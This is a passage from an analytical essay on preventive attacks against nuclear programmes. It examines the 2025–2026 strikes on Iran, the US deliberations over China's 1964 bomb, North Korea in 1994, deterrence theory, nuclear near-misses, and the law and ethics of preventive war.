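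Ben Ari (2026) wrote in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support. In November, Trump's party lost control of Congress, partly because of the war.

Not all of this belongs in W, the cost of attacking to stop a bomb, because the war had other aims, though the nuclear danger was Trump's main public justification for it. The raids of June 2025 had seemed to show that such an attack could be short, with few losses, but the second attack turned into a regional war within days. A government that plans a series of raids, each meant to undo the rebuilding since the last, has to account for the chance of such a war for each one.

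### How much delay the attacks bought

Defenders of the attacks can point to real results. Before June 2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week. To build one now, it would have to recover its 60 per cent enriched uranium, enrich it further in a hidden hall and turn it into metal without its main conversion plants. Any of these steps could take months. Many of Iran's experts are dead, Israeli intelligence is watching, and a mistake could lead to more bombing. Iran has also lost much of its leadership, and the blockade is hurting its economy. Eighteen months after the first strikes, there is no sign that it has a weapon.

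Critics reply that the most dangerous part of the programme survived. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, whom Jakes quotes, wrote that Trump's "military misadventures did not, and cannot" destroy Iran's capacity to make nuclear weapons. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that the capability "is largely still there". They are right that the uranium and the knowledge survived, but Geranmayeh's phrase understates the loss of three enrichment plants. The evidence better fits the view of the officials and experts Jakes consulted, who said the war may have slowed the programme but had not stopped it.

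Iran's lack of a bomb is weak evidence that the attacks worked. If American intelligence was right in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, Iran would probably not have one now even without the attacks. The effect of the Osirak raid is hard to measure for the same reason. A delay is worth most if Iran was about to build a weapon, and there is little public evidence that it was.

A small change in Iran's intentions could also cancel the benefit. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance each year that Iran would decide to build a bomb, which adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years. If the attacks made a bomb impossible for two years, only eight years of risk would remain, and the ten-year total would fall to about 34 per cent. But if the attacks also raised the yearly chance to a little over 6 per cent, the total would return to about 40 per cent.

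The world would also get less warning. When inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants, they had a good chance of noticing within weeks if Iran diverted much of its 60 per cent uranium. The United States or Israel could then have attacked with far better evidence. A new effort would probably take Iran longer, but it might be well advanced before anyone outside the country knew about it. Israeli and American spies may provide some of the missing information. They found Iran's commanders and scientists in 2025 and its supreme leader in 2026, but that does not show they could find a few dozen containers of uranium gas.

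No one can know whether the talks of February 2026 would have succeeded. The United States wanted Iran to hand over its enriched uranium, and Iran had long refused to stop enriching altogether. Iran's government may have been stalling. But Iran said it was not enriching, inspectors were slowly returning, and the next meeting was only days away. Waiting for the result of that meeting would have done the United States little harm, and it could still have attacked afterwards. Any agreement now has to settle the same questions about uranium and inspections, as well as the future of a strait that was open before the war.

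## What happens when no one attacks

The value of an attack depends on how dangerous the rival would be with a bomb (R in the expected-value calculation). The best test of forecasts of that danger is a case in which a government considered attacking but decided against it, and the rival then got the bomb. One such case is China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, after American officials had spent almost two years studying how to stop it.

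### What Kennedy's officials feared

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that in January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese sites.

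American officials worried more about the political effects of a Chinese bomb than about a Chinese nuclear attack. Asian governments might decide that communism was winning and loosen their ties with Washington, and India or Japan might want bombs of their own. In 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed encouraging India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to start down "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

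In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids and a single tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering note as acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. China could sign a treaty under threat and later break it, and an American attack might bring retaliation. He thought an attack would be much safer if Moscow approved.

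### The approach to Moscow

In July 1963 Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Kennedy had considered giving up a planned NATO missile force in exchange, because the Soviet government disliked the role it would give West Germany. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said a bomb would make China "more restrained", since countries without one shouted the loudest. He also still hoped to repair relations with Beijing, and could hardly be seen plotting with Washington against another communist state.

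Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, visited Washington that September and proposed landing commandos at the nuclear sites. CIA officials told him this was feasible. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba.

Baotou was also the wrong target. American analysts mistakenly thought the plant there housed a reactor making plutonium for the first Chinese bomb. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant the analysts knew about but thought was far from finished. Even a perfect raid on Baotou might have done little to delay the test.

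In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs reported that bombing China's nuclear sites was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. They probably suggested this because their plan for a conventional attack required many flights.

### Robert Johnson's studies

In 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote the government's first detailed study of what China could do with a bomb, at more than 200 pages. He started from the fact that American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. If China used a nuclear weapon first, it would risk losing its own small force and much else, so he thought first use "exceedingly unlikely" unless the mainland was under serious attack. China had also been cautious in its use of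 force, and he expected it to remain so.

Johnson expected the military problems to be ones Washington already had, such as border probes and support for revolutionaries. Even long-range missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He worried more about the political danger that China's neighbours might be frightened into accommodating it. He proposed reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia to help them without using nuclear weapons.

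In his second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964), he estimated that an attack would put the known sites out of operation for four or five years at best. The United States could not be sure it had found every site. To stop China for longer, it would also have to destroy laboratories, which look like ordinary buildings from the air, and probably kill the scientists. Otherwise it would have to decide whether to attack again "under less favorable circumstances" once China had rebuilt.

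Johnson did see some advantages in attacking early. It would be militarily easier, because China could hide finished bombs, and destroying the sites might also remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he thought the Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify serious political damage or a high risk of war. He preferred to reserve an attack, ideally a covert one, for a war that China had started.

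McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, thought a summary of the first study understated the problem. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later raised a better objection. He argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, so China might need only a few missiles to make Washington hesitate.

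### The test and what followed

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China's nuclear test happen than to attack China unprovoked and without allies, and he approved their advice the same day. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, once more and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

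China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that the test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months. The State Department had announced in September that a test might be near, which made the event less of a shock. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Taiwan's government demanded air strikes, but most of Asia stayed calm.

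Some Americans kept looking for reasons to attack China. In 1965, navy officials expected it to have missile submarines within a few years and proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. By then, it had been working with the United States against the Soviet Union for a decade.

In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin considers Mao's China a harder case than Iraq, Iran or North Korea. China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and lost millions of people in domestic upheavals, and Mao talked lightly of surviving a nuclear war. Yet it built few nuclear weapons for decades and never used one. Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good".

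That is probably right, though "undoubtedly" is too strong. The Chinese bomb gave India a reason to build its own, which India tested in 1974, and Pakistan then followed India. China also helped Pakistan with a weapon design in the early 1980s. The asymmetry that reassured Robert Johnson did not last, because China now has some 600 warheads, many of which can reach American cities. An advocate of attacking could fairly count all of this among the harms of waiting. But an attack in 1964 that delayed the Chinese bomb by four or five years would not have prevented any of it, and it would have given Mao a better reason to build a large arsenal quickly.

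### The Soviet threats of 1969

The Soviet Union threatened an attack in 1969, five years after refusing to discuss one. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March and clashed again in Central Asia in August. A Soviet diplomat in Washington then asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had few ways of delivering one.

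The Chinese government took the danger seriously enough to move leaders out of Beijing. It also agreed to border talks, which began in October. If the Soviet threat was a bluff meant to start negotiations, it worked. The threat did not stop China's nuclear programme, and it helped push China towards the United States. It is still uncertain whether Moscow meant to attack, and how much China's few bombs influenced the Soviet decision not to.

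### North Korea and the plan of 1994

North Korea is the best example for advocates of attacking. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to destroy the site with precision weapons. He and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been confident this could be done without spreading radioactive material. The programme depended on one working reactor and one plant for extracting the plutonium. North Korea had recently lost its Soviet patron and was running out of food, so it might have found rebuilding very hard.

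The objection was that a strike might start a war. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders estimated that the first 90 days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. Perry did not recommend the strike and instead supported sanctions and reinforcements. The White House was discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would negotiate.

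Under the agreement signed that October, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian power reactors. The freeze lasted until the end of 2002, when it broke down after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. It now has roughly 50 warheads, by outside estimates, and missiles that can probably reach the American mainland.

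Supporters of a strike on North Korea in 1994 can say that the danger they predicted came true. But the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, longer than Robert Johnson expected bombing to hold back China's nuclear program. American intelligence also thought that North Korea might already have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs, which a strike would have missed.

The case depends on how likely North Korea was to respond to a raid with full-scale war. Suppose such a war would have killed 500,000 people and a later nuclear war would kill 5 million. If the raid was certain to start a war, it had to lower the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. If the raid had only a one-in-five chance of starting a war, 2 points would have been enough. The commander in South Korea thought war was close to certain. North Korea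 has not used its nuclear weapons so far, but 20 years is too short a time to show that it never will.

### Waltz, Sagan and Mueller

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that new nuclear states would behave much as China did. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them, and that they often misjudge how a conventional war will go but cannot misjudge what a nuclear weapon does to a city. An attacker would need to be certain of destroying every enemy bomb, and even a poor country can hide a few. A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter an attack, and others will deter its owner in turn. Waltz expected dictators to be careful too, because they want to stay alive and in power. He later argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable.

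Waltz also doubted that preventive strikes could do much good. Unless the attacker completely destroyed the rival's ability to build a bomb, it would have to keep striking or occupy the country.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for many years, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and do not reliably do what a rational leader would want. Armed forces have their own habits and interests. Many officers favour preventive war, as some American generals did around 1950, and civilians in new nuclear states may be too weak to restrain them. Services may also leave weapons exposed to surprise attack because protecting them is expensive or inconvenient. Complicated systems also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan showed that American nuclear forces had come closer to serious accidents than their good record suggested.

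Sagan's argument makes a rival's bomb look more dangerous, but it doesn't clearly favour attacking. One danger he describes is a preventive attack by a neighbour while the new arsenal is still small. A government that fears such an attack may keep its weapons ready to fire, which makes an accident or a mistaken launch more likely.

John Mueller thinks both men exaggerate how much the bomb matters. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union and the United States were unlikely to fight a third world war anyway, since both had won the second and neither wanted another. He also argues that countries that built the bomb gained little from it, and that efforts to stop proliferation have done more harm than proliferation itself, citing the sanctions on Iraq and the 2003 invasion.

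Gavin agrees with Mueller that a Soviet-American war was far from inevitable without nuclear weapons. But he thinks the crises over Berlin and Cuba would probably not have happened without them, which is hard to reconcile with Mueller's claim that nuclear weapons mattered little. Mueller is more persuasive on the countries that got the bomb later. His argument is weakest on rare events, because one nuclear war could kill more people than all non-proliferation policies combined.

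### Do nuclear states fight or threaten more?

Waltz's theory suggests that two nuclear states should rarely fight each other, and one statistical study estimated that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, later used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference. Where only one of the two states had the bomb, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this happens because a state's interests expand after it gets the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzed their data and found that the increase in low-level conflict depended heavily on how Bell and Miller had compared very different pairs of countries.

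Nuclear states may also fight each other through others. Atwell and Logan (2026) found in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. If they are right, studies that count only direct fighting miss some of the harm, much of which falls on third countries.

Advocates of attacking also fear nuclear blackmail. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour. Nuclear states got their way 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16 per cent of the time.

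Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that such demands are usually about territory or policy. A state cannot seize a province with a nuclear bomb without ruining it, and using one would bring a huge international reaction over a dispute that rarely threatens the attacker's survival. Nuclear weapons did not help South Africa make its neighbours expel the African National Congress in the 1980s, or help China get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979.

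Matthew Kroenig studied another set of crises and found instead that the state with more nuclear weapons tended to win. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva defends his finding as strong across several samples. But about 85 per cent of the entries in the data he used contain no coercive threat. The data also count some military victories as bargaining successes, including the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States had to fight because Iraq ignored its ultimatum.

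The low success rates do not prove that nuclear weapons are useless for blackmail either. States choose which crises to enter, as Downes and Glaser note in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. A weak state that fears its neighbour's bomb may give way before anyone makes a threat, so no crisis appears in the data. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear weapons to help most when a threat takes the target by surprise. An earlier draft of their paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30 per cent.

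None of these studies found that getting the bomb turns a country into a conqueror, but several suggest that it makes a country harder to attack or overrule. Gavin thinks the United States has worked so hard against proliferation mainly because other countries' bombs limit what it can do. This is the fear of a worse peace that Fearon describes.

### Near-misses

The best evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous comes from accidents and false alarms, which could start a war that no government wanted.

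| Date | What happened | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs | In one of them, a single safety switch prevented an explosion |
| 25 October 1962 | During the Cuban missile crisis, an intruder alarm sent nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin towards take-off | An officer stopped them; the intruder, at another base, was probably a bear |
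| 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo | An officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly calmed the captain |
| 9 November 1979 | A training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack | Radars and satellites detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm |
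| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack | They saw that it was heading away from Russia |
| 9 March 2022 | India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan | Pakistan did not retaliate |

Such a list is hard to turn into a probability. If ten incidents each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would was about 10 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 65 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. If Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as real, his superiors might have launched, or they might have waited for radar to confirm it. Some details, especially of what happened on the submarine, come from memories recorded decades later.

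The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that the risk is low, because it is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with one of 1 per cent. The record for newer nuclear states is even shorter. India and Pakistan have both had tested weapons for 28 years, and even at a risk of 2 per cent a year, they would have had a 57 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long. They did fight a conventional war over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. The evidence is also biased, because people can look back on a peaceful record only if they survived. That bias is small for a regional war but serious for one that might kill nearly everyone.

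Near-misses raise R, but they support the case for attacking less than they seem to. The bombs that fell on North Carolina were American, and destroying a rival's programme would not have made them safer. Two of the other incidents happened in the worst crisis of the Cold War, when both sides were ready for an attack. Governments can reduce this kind of risk by keeping fewer weapons on alert, improving their warning systems and talking to each other, all of which are harder after a preventive strike.

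### The strikes nobody made

As the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003), in *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, looked for preventive wars that had been worth fighting and found none. He then looked for wars that governments should have fought but did not, and his best candidate was France's failure to attack when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. He thought that overthrowing Hitler would still have left a powerful and resentful Germany. Nobody in 1936 foresaw the scale of the war to come, so the French could not have attacked for the reason that now seems obvious.

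The proposals to attack the Soviet Union and China look much worse in hindsight. Stalin died within a few years of the 1950 calls for war against him. Mao went from a dire threat to a tacit ally when President Nixon opened relations with Beijing. Betts concludes that conflicts often cool and that an attacker can rarely know war is inevitable.

He also disputed the claim that some governments cannot be deterred. North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 and 1990 attacked their neighbours when Washington had given them little reason to expect American resistance. In the 1991 Gulf War, Washington did warn Saddam Hussein against using chemical or biological weapons, and he did not use them even as he was losing.

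The survey usefully counters the example of Hitler, which influenced Russell and many others. But it has the same limit as the record of peace since 1945. If waiting had led to a nuclear war in 1962, a survey of lost opportunities would have reached very different conclusions. Betts also wrote three years before North Korea first tested a bomb. His examples show that the fears behind preventive war are often wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

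### Treaties, guarantees and other tools

After the Chinese test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, how to stop the bomb from spreading. The committee considered and rejected attacking China, but recommended a much stronger effort against proliferation by other means. Gavin credits it with changing American policy and preparing the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Burr and Richelson think Johnson made the treaty a priority only after more political pressure.

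In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. About 30 have at least explored building a bomb, but only ten have ever built one. Most of the others stopped without being bombed. The table lists some of the better-known cases, though countries usually stopped for several reasons, and historians disagree about how much each one mattered.

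| Country | When it stopped | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1960s | Cost, opposition at home and the likelihood of American help in a war |
| South Korea | Mid-1970s | American threats to withdraw protection |
| Taiwan | 1977, and again in 1988 | American pressure and inspections |
| Argentina and Brazil | About 1990 | Civilian governments and mutual inspections |
| South Africa | About 1990 | Fewer threats abroad and political change at home |
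| Iraq | 1991 | Defeat in war, inspections and sanctions |
| Libya | 2003 | Sanctions, negotiation and the seizure of a centrifuge shipment |
| Syria | 2007 | Israel's air strike |

Of these nine countries, only Syria stopped mainly because of an air strike on its nuclear site. American protection, or the threat of losing it, was decisive in two cases and probably helped in Sweden. Sanctions contributed in Iraq and Libya, and perhaps in South Africa.

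The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure, because most of its members never wanted a bomb. But it gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building one. Only North Korea has joined as a state without nuclear weapons and later tested a bomb, though Iraq and Libya also secretly broke the rules.

Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that a country builds a bomb only if it badly wants one and has the chance to finish it. A country with a reliable and powerful protector has less need of one. A weak country without a protector may want one very much, but stronger enemies can attack before it succeeds. That leaves countries strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, and countries whose protector will shield them but not meet all their security needs. In this theory, the threat of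 preventive war prevents some programmes, so advocates of attacking can argue that it partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons.

A country that guarantees an ally's security may have to fight for that ally, and the ally may doubt that it will. France built a bomb although it belonged to NATO, because its leaders were not sure that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Guarantees also give Washington little influence over its enemies, which are usually the countries that people propose to attack.

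Sanctions are the usual tool against enemies. Nicholas Miller argues that they are more effective than they seem, because most countries that depend on American trade and aid never start a programme for fear of losing them. The United States therefore ends up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to give in, which is why sanctions often seem to fail. His argument helps explain why allies stopped seeking the bomb after the 1970s, but it offers little hope that sanctions would stop a government like North Korea's. Broad sanctions can also do great harm to civilians, as they did in Iraq.

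Sabotage has a weaker record. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Sabotage alone has never clearly ended a programme, though it kills far fewer people than bombing and may gain time for talks.

Negotiated limits have delayed nuclear programs for years but have not provided permanent solutions. North Korea's reactor stayed shut for eight years, and the 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment until the United States left it. Such agreements let inspectors monitor nuclear activity, but they depend on governments that may change their minds, including those offering the rewards.

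Governments' decisions about nuclear weapons also depend on what happens to countries that disarm. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its bombs.

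## Law and ethics of attacking before a threat is imminent

Suppose a hostile state is two years from a bomb, and sanctions and talks have failed to stop it. Its government has attacked neighbours before and often threatens one of them, but there is no evidence that it plans to use the bomb. The threatened neighbour estimates the expected losses as honestly as it can and finds that an attack would reduce them. International law still forbids the neighbour to attack on its own authority. Moral philosophers disagree about such cases, but few would say that the calculation alone justifies an attack.

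### The Charter and the *Caroline*

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" by one state against another. Because the ban includes threats, it rules out ultimatums like Russell's as well as surprise attacks. The Charter came into force on 24 October 1945, four days after *Cavalcade* published his proposal.

The United Nations Charter allows force in two situations. One is when the Security Council authorises it after finding a threat to the peace. Under Article 42, the Council can authorise force even against a distant danger if it thinks measures such as sanctions would not be enough. But nine of its fifteen members have to agree, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

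The other exception to the UN Charter's ban on force is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Many lawyers read this literally, to mean that a state must wait until it is attacked. Others take the word "inherent" to include an older right to stop an attack that is about to happen. The International Court of Justice has not settled the question.

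The usual statement of the older right of self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River at night and burned the ship. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British government accepted this standard and said it had met it.

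Lawyers now treat Webster's letter as a test of necessity and imminence. Under that test, a state may strike first only if an enemy attack is about to come, only force can stop it, and the response is proportionate. A state two years from a bomb is not about to attack with one, and its rival has plenty of time to deliberate.

### The vote on Osirak

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA safeguards system. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but Israel had not, and the agency had testified that its safeguards in Iraq were working. The Council asked Israel to open its nuclear sites to the agency and said Iraq was entitled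 to redress, but imposed no sanctions.

The members had different reasons. The British delegate said, in Webster's language, that there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether an attack might be lawful once those means had failed. The resolution is therefore strong evidence that governments thought this raid illegal, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a rule for all such raids.

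### Can imminence be stretched?

In 2002 the US government tried to redefine imminence rather than reject it as a requirement. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's National Security Strategy that year, argued that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as the sign of an imminent threat. It said rogue states and terrorists could hide their weapons and use them without warning. It also said deterrence was less reliable against them because their leaders were more willing to gamble than Soviet leaders had been. It concluded that the United States "must adapt the concept of imminent threat" to such enemies.

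In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this a distortion of the law. The strategy implied that lawyers had only sometimes insisted on imminence, when they were actually disputing whether even an imminent attack justified striking first. McMahan agrees with the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan that the strategy denied that imminence mattered, rather than revising the concept. Vice President Dick Cheney more or less confirmed this in 2003 when he mocked critics who said the threat from Iraq had not been imminent.

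A better argument for stretching the rule is that imminence matters because it marks the last chance to act. With an ordinary army, that chance comes just before the attack, but with a nuclear programme it may come years earlier, before a reactor starts or the uranium is moved into a tunnel. A state that waits until its rival is loading a missile may no longer be able to defend itself.

In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, described a test for whether an attack is imminent. Its factors include how probable and how damaging the attack would be and whether there will be other chances to stop it. Jack Goldsmith, a former US government lawyer, thought the test differed from the Bush doctrine only in name, while Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, saw a big difference. How much the test permits depends largely on whether it requires evidence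 that someone is planning an attack, or only that someone hostile will soon be able to carry one out.

The last-chance argument is mistaken because a rival that gets a bomb can still be deterred from using it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. If losing the chance to bomb a programme were enough to justify an attack, a government could attack any unfriendly country that was about to bury an enrichment plant. A looser reading of imminence is defensible only if it also requires good evidence that the rival intends to attack, and that evidence is missing in the two-year case.

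Some lawyers think the law is loosening. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that governments have steadily widened self-defence through practice, and that the changes have followed the interests of the strongest states. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in a handbook on the law of force, also finds that the rule on timing is still changing, especially for terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The near silence after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 fits this view, but governments may also keep quiet about an attack they consider illegal if they welcome the result.

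### The High-level Panel

After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel to review the rules on the use of force. In its 2004 report, the panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but rejected a right to attack alone against more distant dangers, such as a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. The panel said that a state with good arguments and evidence for attacking should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and the state could ask again later.

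The panel was right that there would be time before the rival attacked, but the programme might become too hard to bomb before then. The panel's second argument does not depend on timing. So many states feel threatened that a right to attack unilaterally would endanger everyone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

The panel also listed five questions for the Council to ask before authorising force:

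- Is the threat serious and clear enough?
- Is the main purpose to stop that threat?
- Have all reasonable alternatives been explored?
- Is the proposed force the minimum needed?
- Is it likely to work without making things worse than doing nothing would?

A favourable expected value settles most of the last question and part of the first, but the Council would still have to consider the other three and vote. Governments never adopted the list. The panel responded to complaints about the veto by calling for Council reform, which has not happened either. That response is unlikely to reassure a government that expects a Russian or American veto.

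### The attacks on Iran

Israel told the Security Council that its June 2025 attack was a response to an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Most specialists who published opinions at the time thought the attacks were illegal. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at Reading, argued that they failed even the loosest plausible version of the test for self-defence, because there was little evidence that Iran had committed itself to using a nuclear weapon against Israel once it had one. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had even decided to build one.

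Some defenders of the attack avoided the issue of imminence by arguing that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and had armed groups that attacked it, so, they argued, Israel did not need a new justification for each battle. But direct fire between the two had stopped almost eight months earlier, and bombing enrichment plants does little to defend against missile attacks that are already over. The same argument would also have allowed Iran to resume the war whenever it liked.

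The attack of February 2026 is harder to defend. Eight months had passed since the June ceasefire, and talks were due to continue within days. Article 51 does not permit an attack to change a government or to punish it for killing protesters. Iran was keeping inspectors away from its enriched uranium, as defenders of the attack can point out, but breaking safeguards does not give other states a right to attack. The IAEA's board can report the matter to the Security Council, as it did in September 2026, more than six months after the war began.

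### Walzer's line

An illegal attack might still be morally right, because the law can be too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first a little earlier than Webster allowed, once it faces a sufficient threat. The enemy must clearly intend harm, it must be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this test in 1967, even though an Egyptian attack may not have been hours away.

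The case for attacking the state two years from a bomb probably fails the first part of the test, because threats and past wars do not prove that the state intends to use this weapon. It is certainly preparing something, though, and waiting may increase the risk. Walzer would still object to an attack with a favourable expected value. He doubts anyone can calculate that value, because nobody can rerun history to see which wars were worth fighting. He also thinks such reasoning treats the step from diplomacy to killing as just another policy choice.

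Walzer later softened his view. In 2002 he opposed invading Iraq but defended the Osirak raid, and suggested that weapons of mass destruction had narrowed the gap between pre-emption and prevention.

### Luban's rule and its exception

David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks which rule would have the best results if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a general right of preventive war, even for governments acting in good faith. Such a right would permit far more wars, precisely in situations where reasonable people disagree and fear leads to bad judgment. Governments acting in bad faith would also abuse it, but Luban gives this less weight.

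On this view, a favourable calculation in a single case does not justify a preventive war, because the same permission would cover other governments that calculated wrongly. One objection is that more preventive wars now could mean fewer and smaller wars later. Luban replies that nobody can test this by experiment, and that states that went to war whenever it suited them devastated Europe in the twentieth century.

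Luban makes an exception for rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. When such a state arms, it may be so likely to attack that the attack counts as imminent, even if it is years away. He suggests a probability of 80 per cent as an example of where the threshold might be.

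Luban warns against reaching 80 per cent by adding up small yearly risks. A 10 per cent chance of attack each year passes that figure after a little over 15 years, but an enemy that is 90 per cent likely not to attack this year probably has no intention of attacking. At the 1 per cent yearly risk in the earlier example, it would take 160 years. Many cases that pass the expected-value test would therefore fail his.

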